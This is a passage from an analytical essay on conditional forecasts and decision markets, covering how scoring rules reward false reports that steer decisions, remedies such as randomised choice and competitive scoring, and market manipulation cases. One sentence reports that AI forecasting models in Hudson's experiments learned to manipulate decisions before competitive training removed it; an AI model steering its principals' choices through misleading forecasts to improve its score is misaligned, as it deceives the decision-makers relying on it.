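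The figures of 37 days and two to three days are consistent because one is for a wait that applies to each new model and the other is for a single postponed training run. A reader has to know exactly which policy and outcome a direct estimate covers, just as with a condition.

Direct estimates depend on the model used to make them. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, so their result doesn't independently test that group's views. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international slowdown, and a tiny effect from a voluntary delay supports that case. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, but observation can't confirm or refute it, because nobody will see the world in which Anthropic trained its model on schedule.

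A platform can, however, score conditional forecasts whenever the condition comes true. A survey could ask each forecaster for the probability of an accident if the law passes and if it doesn't, and then for the same two probabilities if a coin toss decided whether it passed. In the regulation example, the honest answers are 50% and 32%, then 35% and 50%. The platform can score only the first pair. But an official who saw both pairs would know that the forecaster expects the law to make an accident less likely, and that the first pair gives a higher probability with the law because of when such laws pass.

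## Decision markets, where the forecast affects the condition

The standard way of scoring a conditional forecast is proper only if the forecaster can't influence the condition. In a decision market, forecasters are supposed to influence it. The organiser runs one conditional market for each possible action, then applies a decision rule such as "take the action with the best forecast". In Hanson's original design, everyone who bet on the other actions gets a refund. A false forecast can therefore cause the organiser to reject an action, in which case the forecast is never scored.

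### How a false forecast pays

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Boeken and colleagues adapt one of their examples. Its numbers could apply to an agency that can fund one of two methods for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. Method A has a 50% chance of success and method B has a 25% chance. The agency asks a forecaster about both and funds whichever gets the higher forecast.

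If the forecaster is honest, the agency funds A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. Suppose the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and an honest 25% for B. The agency then funds B, and the expected score is

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster scores better with the false report, even though it halves the chance of success. The forecaster's track record won't reveal the lie, because only the forecast for B is scored, and that forecast was right.

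When the true probability is p, a report of r has an expected Brier score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as the first section showed. The forecaster normally controls only the first term, but here they can also change the second by steering the agency towards an action with a different p. The second term is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero as the result becomes certain, so the forecaster gets a better expected score when the agency picks the more predictable action, even if that action is worse.

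*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. Certain patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An honest forecaster leads the hospital to provide the care and expects a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who falsely claims that the care would raise the risk above 90% leads the hospital to withhold it and expects a better score, 0.09, for correctly predicting that most patients will die.

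Markets add another motive to misreport, because they pay traders for improving on the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in solar or wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, and the correction earns nothing because the solar forecast is never scored. So the trader also claims that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, which the trader believes is the worse option, and the trader expects a Brier score 0.11 better than that of the forecast they corrected.

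Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes an honest report on every action strictly better than all other reports. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision market that can leave an action with no chance of selection. Suppose two experts disagree only about method A, and the agency is certain not to fund it. No outcome can then test their disagreement, so any given report has the same expected score for both experts. The same report is therefore best for both, even though their honest reports would differ.

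### Giving every action a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve the problem by having the organiser choose partly at random.

1. Forecasters predict the result of every action.
2. The organiser gives each action some chance of selection, with most of it going to the action that looks best.
3. The organiser draws an action by lot and carries it out.
4. The organiser scores the forecasts for that action and divides each score by the chance the action had.

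A forecast about an action with a 5% chance of being chosen is scored one time in 20, but dividing the score by 5% multiplies it by 20. Its expected contribution is therefore the same as if the organiser were certain to test the action, so the forecaster can no longer gain by changing which action the organiser takes.

In the agency example, suppose the method with the higher forecast gets a 95% chance and the other gets 5%. The expected Brier scores are as follows.

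| How the agency chooses and scores | Honest report (A 50%, B 25%) | False report (A 20%, B 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Draws by lot, ordinary score | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Draws by lot, score divided by the chance | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Random choice alone barely helps, because the agency will probably never test the false forecast. If the agency also divides the score by the probability of the choice it made, the expected penalty for the false report is 0.09 higher than for the honest one, which is the squared difference between the false 20% and the honest 50%.

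Chen and colleagues compare the organiser to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. They will give every question equal attention if the assistant might pick any of them and gives more weight to the less likely ones.

Forecasters don't need to know in advance how likely the organiser is to choose each action. The organiser can set these probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, as long as forecasters trust that every action will have a nonzero probability and that their scores will be divided by the probability of the action chosen. As in ordinary prediction markets, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for a trader who considers just the current trade. A trader who plans to return might mislead the others now and profit by correcting them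 later.

### What the lottery costs

The lottery sometimes makes the organiser take an action that everyone expects to be worse. With a 5% chance for method B, the agency's overall chance of success falls from 50% to 48.75%. With a 1% chance it falls only to 49.75%, but the scores become more extreme. A forecaster who gives 20% to something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.64. Dividing that by the probability of the action gives 12.8 if the action had a 5% chance, and 64 if it had a 1% chance.

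The organiser's largest possible payment grows in the same way, so the budget sets a minimum chance for each action:

minimum chance = largest payment before division / budget

If the forecasts for an action could earn up to $500 before that amount is divided by the action's chance of being chosen, an organiser with $10,000 has to give the action at least a 5% chance. An organiser with $50,000 can go down to 1%. Chen and colleagues recommend giving each action its minimum chance and adding whatever remains to the best one. If 30 actions each need 5%, the minimums add up to 150%, so the organiser can't run the lottery within the budget. A larger budget allows fewer bad decisions without raising the forecasters' average pay, which doesn't depend on the chances.

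The harder problem is convincing people that the decision-maker will follow the lottery. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a project manager uses a decision market to choose between two software developers. The manager would have to be willing to hire the slower one if the lottery selected that developer, which Chen and colleagues admit is "simply not credible". Hudson adds that decision-makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they would take each action.

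Congress won't pass an AI law it considers harmful just because a random draw selected it. A random draw is more realistic when an organisation makes many small, similar decisions, for example if a regulator has to assign one of two inspection methods to each of 200 AI companies. A few companies would get the method that looks worse, as some patients do in a medical trial.

### Contracts that pay more for unlikely actions

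Most traders are used to buying contracts, and few would accept an open-ended debt for a bad forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the divided score into contracts that traders can buy. Each contract names an action and an outcome. If the organiser takes the action and the outcome follows, the contract pays $1 divided by the probability that the organiser would take that action. Otherwise it pays nothing.

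Suppose the agency has a 5% chance of selecting method B, and B has a 25% chance of success if selected. A contract on B's success pays $20 if the agency selects B and B succeeds. The probability of that is 0.05 × 0.25, so the contract is worth $0.25 on average, and its price equals the probability of success given B. But unlike the called-off bet in the first section, this contract gives no refund if the agency chooses A. A buyer who knows that B is underpriced will lose the whole stake at least 95% of the time.

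Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader who makes a given change to the forecasts has the same expected profit under both systems, but the worst cases are very different. In their example, which uses a log score, a trader raises the forecast for one action from 50% to 88% and lowers another from 50% to 27%. If the first action has a 5% chance of being chosen, their formulas give the following largest possible losses.

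| | Trader | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Divided scores | $28.70 | $11.30 |
| Contracts | $2.10 | $37.90 |

With contracts, the trader pays about $2.10 at the start and can't lose more. The organiser takes on the rest of the risk. Nobody can know its size in advance, because traders can keep buying contracts on the unlikely action, each of which costs less than a dollar and may pay $20.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could carry this risk. For every dollar an insurer received in advance, it would owe $20 if the organiser drew the 5% action. The insurer would only break even on average at that rate, so a commercial insurer would also charge a fee. The whole scheme also assumes that traders care only about average profit. Many people would rather not buy a ticket that nearly always loses, however good their information is.

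### Random choice and selection effects

The lottery can also remove the selection effect described in the previous section. In that section's coin market, coin B had a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The refunds led traders to overprice it.

Suppose the organiser flips the leading coin with a 95% chance and the other with a 5% chance, then divides each score by the chance that coin had of being flipped. In 59 of 100 cases, coin B always lands heads and therefore leads. The organiser flips it in about 56 of those cases, and dividing by 0.95 brings their weight back to 59. In the other 41 cases coin B trails, so the organiser flips it in only about two, and dividing by 0.05 brings their weight back to 41. The best forecast for coin B is therefore 59%, its true chance of landing heads.

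The same calculation works for the AI law in that section. Congress passed the law in 80% of the futures with alarming incidents and in 20% of the calm ones. If a platform divided scores by 0.8 in alarming futures and by 0.2 in calm ones, the best forecast of an accident given the law would be 35%, which is the risk if somebody imposed the law regardless of circumstances. But nobody knows how likely Congress was to pass a particular law in a particular year. If the platform instead divided all scores by the law's overall 50% chance of passing, the best forecast of an accident would still be the misleading 50%. Boeken and colleagues discuss estimating such chances from data, and say it is unclear whether any method can do so without biasing the scores.

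Deciding a few bills at random would help little if the platform still scored every decision. As calculated in the previous section, deciding bills by coin toss 5% of the time would shrink the misleading gap only from 18 percentage points to about 16.

The platform could instead score only the decisions that Congress made by coin toss. That would remove the bias, but the platform would score each branch only 2.5% of the time. A forecaster who believes 35% and reports 50% would lose 0.0006 on average, far too little to justify any research. Multiplying the scores by 40 would restore the incentive, but then one unlucky forecast would count as much as 40 ordinary ones. If Congress decided more laws by coin toss, the scores would be less extreme, but more laws would be left to chance.

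### Paying for a good recommendation

An organiser who won't choose actions at random can ask for less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a firm that asks an expert which action is best, always follows the advice, and pays the expert based on the result. The simplest way to do this is to give the expert shares in the project, so that the expert wants it to do well.

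If the firm sells the shares at rising prices, it can also learn how well the expert expects the project to do. Suppose each share pays $1 if the chosen method succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. An expert who recommends method A, which has a 50% chance of success, buys shares until the price reaches 50 cents. The 50 shares cost $12.75 and pay $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25. An expert who recommended method B, which has a 25% chance, would stop at 25 shares and expect a profit of only $3. The expert does best by recommending A, and the number of shares bought shows how likely the expert thinks A is to succeed.

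Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment scheme that always rewards the best recommendation can strictly reward honesty about the recommended project's expected value, but not about any other feature of its possible results. A bonus for predicting those other features would push the expert towards predictable projects. In one of their examples, the best action has many equally likely results, while a worse action is certain to lead to a bad result. Under a quadratic score, the expert would recommend the worse action.

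The firm can work out the probability from the expected value when there are only two possible results, such as success and failure, but with more results it could miss an important difference between policies. For example, two AI policies might cause the same average damage, one through frequent small accidents and the other through a rare catastrophe. The expert's purchases would not distinguish these policies, and would provide no forecast for policies the expert didn't recommend.

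The method also restricts what the firm can do with several experts. No expert may bet against the project, since that would give them a reason to recommend a bad one. The firm also can't pay experts according to how much they changed its mind, as prediction markets do. An expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects a profit from the shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying experts according to how valuable their information seems before they reveal it, which requires the firm to judge that value.

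Hudson objects that the firm has to put a number on how good each result is. That is easy when the result is a company's profits, but harder when a government has to weigh AI accidents against the benefits of AI.

### Combining good advice with accurate forecasts

Boeken and colleagues study what happens when a forecast can influence the choice in any way. They first show why a conditional forecast is useful here. In their example, officials order social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of many COVID-19 infections above 50%. Distancing always prevents the infections, and without it they always occur. Every unconditional forecast is then wrong, because one above 50% leads to distancing and few infections, and any other leads to no distancing and many infections. The conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever officials do.

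This works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the officials' decision. AI forecasts may not meet that requirement. A platform might publish a high chance of an accident if no law passes. Companies might then become more careful even though Congress did nothing, which would make the forecast too high.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues prove that no such rule, except those that give the same score whatever the forecast, makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every way forecasts might affect the choice of action. Giving every action some chance of being chosen doesn't change this unless the score also depends on those chances.

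The failure can extend to the forecast the platform does score. Suppose a legislature will adopt a plan if forecasters give it at least a 20% chance of reaching some goal. The true chance is 10% with the plan and 50% without it. If a forecaster honestly says 10%, the legislature rejects the plan, and the forecaster's 50% forecast for the case without it has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster says 20%, the legislature adopts the plan, and the forecaster gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.10 despite exaggerating the plan's chances.

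One of the solutions that Boeken and colleagues propose adds a small bonus for accuracy to a payment for good results:

payment = value of the result + bonus size × accuracy of the forecast for the chosen action

Value and accuracy both run from 0 to 1. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions, so that it can never make up for a worse recommendation. In the agency example, the difference between A and B is 0.25. With a bonus size of 0.2, and accuracy measured as 1 minus the Brier score, an honest report earns 0.65 on average and the false one 0.41. With a bonus size of 5, the honest report earns 4.25 and the false one 4.31, so the forecaster would again steer the agency to the worse method.

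This goes beyond what Oesterheld and Conitzer thought possible in general, because it assumes the decision-maker knows in advance a minimum difference between the actions. Boeken and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable for a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. The bonus would have to be tiny for a close decision, which is usually the kind people want advice on.

Their other solution removes the reward for predictability from the Brier score. The organiser estimates only the squared error (r − p)² and leaves out p(1 − p). This requires several cases in which the organiser took the same action. If an outcome followed in a share m of n cases, the estimated penalty is

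(r − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

For example, if a forecaster said 20% and the method succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, the penalty is 0.04 − 0.027, or about 0.013. The subtraction corrects for chance, since even a correct forecast will rarely match the observed share exactly. A single penalty can be negative, but on average it equals the true squared error.

An honest forecaster now expects a penalty of zero whichever action the organiser takes, and so gains nothing by steering the choice. But in the agency example, the forecaster who lies about method A also expects a penalty of zero, because the agency tests only B. The rule removes the motive for lying but doesn't penalise the lie unless the organiser also gives every action some chance of being chosen. It also needs at least two cases for each action. A regulator that inspects many companies can collect those, but Congress won't pass the same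 AI law repeatedly. All these results assume that nothing outside the forecast affects both the choice and the outcome, which is false in the example of the frightened legislature.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. With two, each receives their own score minus the other's, so one's gain is always the other's loss. If the decision-maker picks a more predictable action, both scores improve equally and the difference stays the same, so neither forecaster benefits from steering the choice.

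The decision-maker also has to stop the two forecasters from hiding a good action by understating its chances. To do this, the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster says 20% for method A while the other honestly says 50%. The agency uses the 50% and funds A, so the false forecast is scored and loses by 0.09 on average. If both said 20%, either could win the same 0.09 by switching to the truth. Overstating method B's chances doesn't help either, because the agency then funds B and the exaggerated forecast is scored.

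Hudson proves that with this arrangement the decision-maker always takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it, without using a lottery or assigning a number to each result. Only zero-sum scores achieve this. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the rejected actions, but no strict reason to be accurate about them. In Hudson's computer experiments in a simple environment, AI models trained on the competitive score became more accurate and led to better decisions, and the training could remove manipulation a model had already learned.

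The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, they can again have a motive to steer the decision. Suppose method A has a 50% chance of success and method B has 45%, but one forecaster mistakenly gives B only 5%. A better-informed rival can report 51% for B, which makes the agency fund it, and then expects to win by about 0.16. If the rival had reported honestly, the agency would have funded A, and neither would have won anything because they agree on A's chances. Forecasters' mistakes also make it riskier to believe the more favourable forecast, because the action that looks best may be the one that somebody has overrated most.

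In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson notes that pairing off traders would make decision markets efficient too. But if competition already produces honest forecasts, a decision-maker could ask the experts instead of running a market.

An even simpler arrangement gives the two tasks to different people. An adviser recommends an action and receives shares in the result. A forecaster then predicts what will happen if the decision-maker follows the advice, and earns an ordinary proper score. The forecaster can't affect the choice, so they do best by reporting honestly. The adviser and forecaster don't need to have the same information.

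### Public forecasts with a little influence

Most public forecasts about AI laws are very unlike decision markets, because lawmakers may hear about a forecast but also listen to voters, companies and each other. Othman and Sandholm's result still means that honesty isn't exactly optimal, but the scoring rule creates only a small distortion when the forecast has little influence on lawmakers.

The AI law example shows how small. The honest forecasts of an accident are 50% given the law and 32% without it, so the best expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.218. A forecaster who cares only about the score would slightly prefer that the law fails. Suppose that raising the forecast given the law by 10 percentage points makes the law 1 point less likely to pass, an influence of 0.1. The best exaggeration is roughly

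influence × difference in expected scores / (2 × P(condition)) = 0.1 × 0.032 / (2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. The selection effect in the same example is far larger, since it makes a law that lowers the risk by 15 points appear to raise it by 18. On a platform with hundreds of forecasters, each of them moves the published number only a little, so the distortion would be smaller still. Unlikely conditions need more care, because the chance of the condition is in the denominator. With the same influence and a 5% chance that the law passes, the best exaggeration would be about 3 points. A forecaster who wants the law to pass or fail for other reasons has a much stronger motive, which the next section covers.

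Few of the remedies would work for such a forecast. Congress doesn't choose at random with known probabilities, so a platform can't use divided scores or the contracts based on them. Congress also doesn't promise to follow one expert's recommendation, or repeat the same decision often enough to estimate squared errors. But a platform can use the competitive part of Hudson's scheme by subtracting the other forecasters' average score on the same branch. Forecasters would then have no reason to prefer a branch just because it is easier to predict, though they might still prefer one where they know more than the others.

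The theorems apply fully when a decision depends on a forecast. Suppose an AI company promises to release a model only if a forecaster puts the chance of a serious accident below 5%. The forecaster believes 6%, and the platform uses Metaculus's Baseline score. If the forecaster answers honestly, the company holds the model back, the platform annuls the forecast, and the forecaster earns no points. An answer of 4.9% gets the model released and earns about 67 points on average. A lottery would be a poor remedy, because the company would sometimes release a model that the forecaster considers too dangerous. If the platform instead subtracted the score of a colleague who had honestly said 6%, the answer of 4.9% would lose about 0.2 points on average.

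## Manipulating the price, the condition or the resolution

The forecasters in the previous section misreported only to improve their scores, but someone with a stake in the decision may be willing to lose money or points on a forecast. Suppose a strict AI law would cost an AI company $50 million. No forecasting platform pays anything like that for accuracy, so the company could afford many bad bets if they helped stop the law.

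The company could manipulate the price, the condition or the resolution. It could distort the published forecast by buying contracts on "an accident if the law passes", which would make the law look dangerous. It could change the condition by, for example, lobbying Congress to rewrite the bill so that it places no duties on AI developers. Or it could wait until Congress has passed the bill and then bribe or pressure whoever rules on whether it counts as an AI law. A campaign group that supports the law could do the same in the opposite direction. Each kind of manipulation needs its own defence, since attracting more traders, for example, may correct a false price but can't correct a false ruling.

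### An experiment with two urns

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) ran an experiment with three-step rounds, which they believe was the first to isolate how refunds affect traders' honesty.

1. A computer filled two urns with 100 balls each, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and told the participants how many.
2. Participants traded in two markets, one for each urn, on whether a ball drawn from it would be black. An automated market maker took the other side of every trade.
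3. A computer playing the decision-maker chose an urn, drew a ball from it and refunded all bets on the other urn. A black ball counted as success.

The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A test of the rules excluded nearly half of the applicants. The rest played eight rounds in about 15 minutes and earned $2.49 on average. They had no stake in which urn the computer chose, but in about half of the rounds the starting prices left more profit in the market for the worse urn. A participant could then push down the price of the better urn, so that the computer drew from the worse one and refunded the bets that had pushed the price down. On average this paid five times as much as honest trading.

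Four groups played under different decision rules.

| How the computer chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price | Computer chose the worse urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| It drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| Coin toss | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| By lot, favouring the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

When manipulation paid, the errors in the two prices added up to about 33 points in the first group and nearly 6 points more in each of the two groups whose prices influenced the choice. When it didn't pay, the groups did not differ significantly. People therefore did manipulate, but this led them to rank the urns wrongly only about four more times in 100. Clumsy trading caused more wrong rankings, since the first group ranked the urns wrongly 17.4% of the time even though its members knew the urns' contents and had no reason to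 lie.

The lottery didn't reduce manipulation, and it led to many more bad choices. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' scheme from the previous section, because the experiment apparently didn't divide payments by each urn's chance of being chosen. Theory also predicts that a lottery barely helps without that division.

In a second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs under a time limit. In half of the treatments a coin toss made the decision, and in the other half the higher price always did. The price errors were 0.6 points smaller when prices decided, and Teschner and colleagues concluded that a second trader had eliminated manipulation. That conclusion is too strong, because the standard error was 5 points. The result is consistent with errors up to about 9 points larger when prices decided, which is more than the whole effect in the first experiment.

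Other traders can't correct a price that changes in the last second before a market closes. The American Civics Exchange, which gave cash prizes for trading on politics, found in its first month that traders were moving prices just before its monthly deadline, so it switched to a random, unannounced closing time on the final day.

### Traders with an outside stake

The urn experiment left out people who care about the decision, and the evidence on them is mixed. Hanson, Oprea and Porter found in a 2006 laboratory experiment that manipulators could not make prices less accurate. A later model by Hanson and Oprea suggests that manipulators can improve accuracy. A company that overpays for "accident" contracts gives informed people a reason to trade, because they can profit by selling to it. But in a 2013 experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter, manipulators succeeded in misleading people who were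 watching the market. Gimpel and Teschner also observed manipulation that year, in conditional decision markets where the experts had a stake outside the market.

Laboratory markets are small and short-lived, so a test on live markets is more informative. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 Manifold markets into three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

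Other traders pushed the prices partway back, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up on markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes.

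One explanation is that traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a forecast rise from 30% to 35% may suspect that the buyer knew something, and so won't fully reverse the move. A much larger jump would look less plausible and might not last. Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or a duplicate on another platform that gave an independent probability. Conditional questions about AI policy often have none of these. Hanson's argument that manipulators attract informed traders holds only where such traders exist and find the market worth their time.

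### Why refunds make manipulation cheap

Manifold's pricing formula gives the cost of moving a forecast. Suppose an automated market maker holds 100 Yes and 100 No contracts, which gives a price of 50%. A buyer who spends $10.55 raises the price to 55% and receives about 20.1 Yes contracts. If the true probability is 50%, the contracts are worth $10.05 on average, so the manipulation costs about 50 cents. In a conditional market, the buyer loses this money only if the condition comes true. If the condition has a 5% chance, the expected cost falls to about 2.5 cents.

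A manipulator can do even better by betting on the branch it wants to prevent. The AI company wants the law to fail, so it buys "accident if the law passes". If the high price helps persuade Congress to reject the law, the market refunds the company's bets and the manipulation costs it nothing. A campaign group that wants the law can buy "accident if no law passes" and get its money back if Congress passes one.

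Manipulation may cost little even when the manipulator has to move the price on the branch they want. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, gives the example of a cryptocurrency organisation that approves a proposal if its token trades at least 2% higher given approval than given rejection. Someone proposes that the organisation pay them $1 million for useless consulting. The token is worth $1.00 given rejection and $0.98 given approval, so the proposer has to hold the approval price at $1.02 and overpays by 4 cents a token. If other traders sell them 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000, well below the $1 million. If the proposal fails, the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it.

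A commenter doubted that this would work in practice, because approving one such proposal would lead traders to expect more. Traders might then value the token at 5% or 10% less if the proposal were approved, instead of 2% less. One reply was that every proposal faces the same 2% test, so approving one doesn't make the next easier to pass.

Vague wording also helps manipulators, because it can deter people who could correct the price from betting. In another of the post's examples, a proposer keeps the details of a deal secret and buys tokens to make it look good. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad, in which case betting against it would earn $26,000, and a 40% chance that it is good, in which case the bet would lose $60,000. The bet would lose $8,400 on average, so the sceptic stays out. The same could happen with an AI bill whose final text nobody has seen, or a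 condition that people could read in two ways.

### The "Pork, Inc." calculation

A market could remove selection effects by settling bets only when a lottery makes the decision. The critic who devised the Bronze Bull example also showed how this rule could encourage manipulation.

Two firms, Pork, Inc. and Honest Little Guy, want the same government contract. The public would be better off if Honest Little Guy got it, but Pork has more money. In 1% of cases, officials award the contract by coin toss and the bets on the winner settle. In the other 99%, the market refunds every bet, and officials choose the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time.

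If Pork keeps its own price higher, it wins the contract from the officials with probability 0.99 × 0.8, or 79.2%. Its bets count only if the lottery takes place and picks Pork, which has a probability of 0.5%. If the contract is worth B to Pork and Pork risks losing L, then

expected gain = 0.792 × B − 0.005 × L

The gain stays positive until L reaches about 158 times B. Pork could therefore risk almost $160 million to win a contract worth $1 million.

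The formula slightly overstates how much the bets help Pork. If officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time, Pork would still have a 20% chance with them without manipulating the price. Having the higher price therefore raises its chance with them by 60 percentage points, which lowers the limit to about 119 times the contract's value. But the formula also assumes that Pork loses its entire stake whenever the bets count, although overpriced contracts usually still pay something.

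Outsiders have little reason to stop Pork. Suppose a trader can pay 50 cents for a contract on Honest Little Guy that is worth 60. The expected profit is 0.5% of 10 cents, or a twentieth of a cent. Tying up 50 cents for a month at 4% a year costs about three times as much.

One reply is that traders shouldn't have to tie up the full amount. If the market let them bet on credit and pay only when the lottery made the bets count, small errors would be worth correcting. The critic answered that traders who lost could then refuse to pay, so the prices would no longer reflect real money at risk. If the market demanded a deposit to prevent this, traders would again have to tie up money.

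The proposal's defender then suggested funding the deposits through a provider that sells claims paying $1 only if the lottery makes a given set of bets count. If the chance of that is 0.5%, each claim should cost about half a cent, and traders could use the claims as their deposits. This addresses the worry about default, but someone still has to supply the money. Outsiders could back $800 million of bets against Pork with $4 million of claims, and the provider would then owe $800 million in one case out of 200. Spreading the risk over many markets would reduce the reserves the provider needs, but only if the other markets were similarly large. Pork could buy the same claims, so its own bets would tie up less money too.

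### Compensating experts for their stake

A decision-maker who knows what an expert stands to gain from a decision can pay the expert an ordinary proper score minus that gain. Boutilier calls this kind of payment a compensation rule in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. The deduction cancels the expert's gain from the decision, so the expert has only the score to maximise.

Suppose a government asks an AI company's chief scientist how likely AI agents are to pass a certain hacking test within a year, and will require licences for AI models if the answer is above 50%. The scientist thinks the probability is 60%, and licensing would cost them $1,000. The government pays them $10,000 × (1 − Brier score) for the forecast. To cancel their financial stake in the decision, it adds $1,000 if it requires licences. Deducting $1,000 if it doesn't would have the same effect on incentives.

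| Forecast | Expected pay for accuracy | Gain from avoiding licences | Total without compensation | Total with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | $7,600 | $0 | $7,600 | $8,600 |
| 50% (false) | $7,500 | $1,000 | $8,500 | $8,500 |

The scientist doesn't need to know the 50% threshold in advance, as long as they can later check which decision the government made. Keeping the threshold secret without paying compensation would reduce the motive to lie but not remove it.

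The expert also has to be willing to take part, and they might prefer to stay silent if they expect the government to make the decision they like without their forecast. To rule this out, the total payoff from an honest forecast has to be at least as large as the expert's gain from their favourite decision, which could require compensation as large as the whole stake. The method therefore suits an employee or consultant with a small stake. It doesn't suit an AI company with $50 million at stake, because a government won't pay the company that much to say that a law is needed.

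If the decision-maker doesn't know the expert's stake, no rule can guarantee honesty. But Boutilier shows that if the decision-maker knows the value of each possible result to the expert to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the decision-maker's estimates are all at the same point in their ranges, such as the middle.

In the licensing example, suppose the government knows only that the scientist's loss is between $900 and $1,100, and pays $1,000. The scientist can then gain at most $100 by changing the decision. Moving a forecast from p to 50% reduces the scientist's expected pay by $10,000 × (p − 0.5)², so lying is worthwhile only if p is within 10 percentage points of the threshold. The government is nearly indifferent between the two decisions when p is close to the threshold, so a mistake does it little harm.

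The rules have two limits for conditional forecasts about AI. They apply only when everyone will see the outcome whatever the decision, as with the hacking test, so they don't cover a branch that the platform annuls. Also, the people who run an open platform rarely know who its forecasters are, let alone what each stands to gain.

### Changing the event or the data

When someone manipulates a market by changing the event itself, there is no false price or ruling to correct. Suppose people have bet on whether a company will finish a large training run by 31 December. If the company delays the run until 2 January, a resolver would be right to rule that the condition failed. An employee who knew about the delay, or arranged it, could profit from it. The delay probably costs more than the company could win on a small market, but this deterrent weakens as the bets grow.

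Threats can also change a branch without changing the condition. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a firm that provides trading services demands a $500,000 grant for work worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its services otherwise. The token falls to $0.965 given rejection, so the approval price needs to be only $0.984. The token is worth $0.99 given approval, so the grant passes without any manipulated trades. An AI company could similarly threaten to withdraw its products from a state that regulates it. Forecasts of the state's economy given regulation would then fall, and they would be accurate if the threat was credible. An organisation that always follows the better forecast can't commit to ignoring threats, so it needs people who can refuse such proposals.

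It may be easier to influence the data that a condition relies on. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2026), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, cites evidence that traders may have moved the price of Bitcoin just before short bets on it settled. Such manipulation could succeed even if the software that reports the price works perfectly. If the condition "scaling continues" is judged using outside estimates of training compute, a company could affect the answer by publishing or withholding details about its models.

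### The Ukraine minerals market

Manipulators can also target the resolution. In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million of trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed resolving it as Yes before the two countries had reached a qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but UMA's token holders voted for Yes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a security failure because the vote stood even though public evidence showed that the answer was wrong.

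Such an attack can be very profitable, because contracts on the false answer may cost almost nothing once people know the true one. An attacker who buys a million of them at 5 cents each spends $50,000 and collects $1 million if the vote favors the false answer.

The attacker may not need a majority of the tokens, because UMA penalizes voters on the losing side, which encourages people to vote with a large holder they expect to win. Rahman and colleagues give the minerals market as an example of this danger. When they wrote, five accounts controlled 45.6% of UMA votes, and 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to decide a question.

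Most UMA votes are far more routine. Of the 3,323 that Liu and colleagues examined, 54% ended as "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the question could be resolved. Another 2% ended as "unknown", and the rest as Yes or No. A platform therefore needs a cheap way to settle ordinary mistakes and a stronger defence for the few cases where someone has a lot to gain.

### How much stake makes a false ruling unprofitable

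Liu and colleagues calculate how much money voters need to put at risk:

required stake = possible gain from a false ruling / share of votes needed to decide it

If a false ruling could earn $1 million and it takes 65% of the votes to decide it, voters have to commit at least $1.54 million in total. Anyone who controls the result then risks at least 65% of that, or $1 million, so they can't profit if they lose it.

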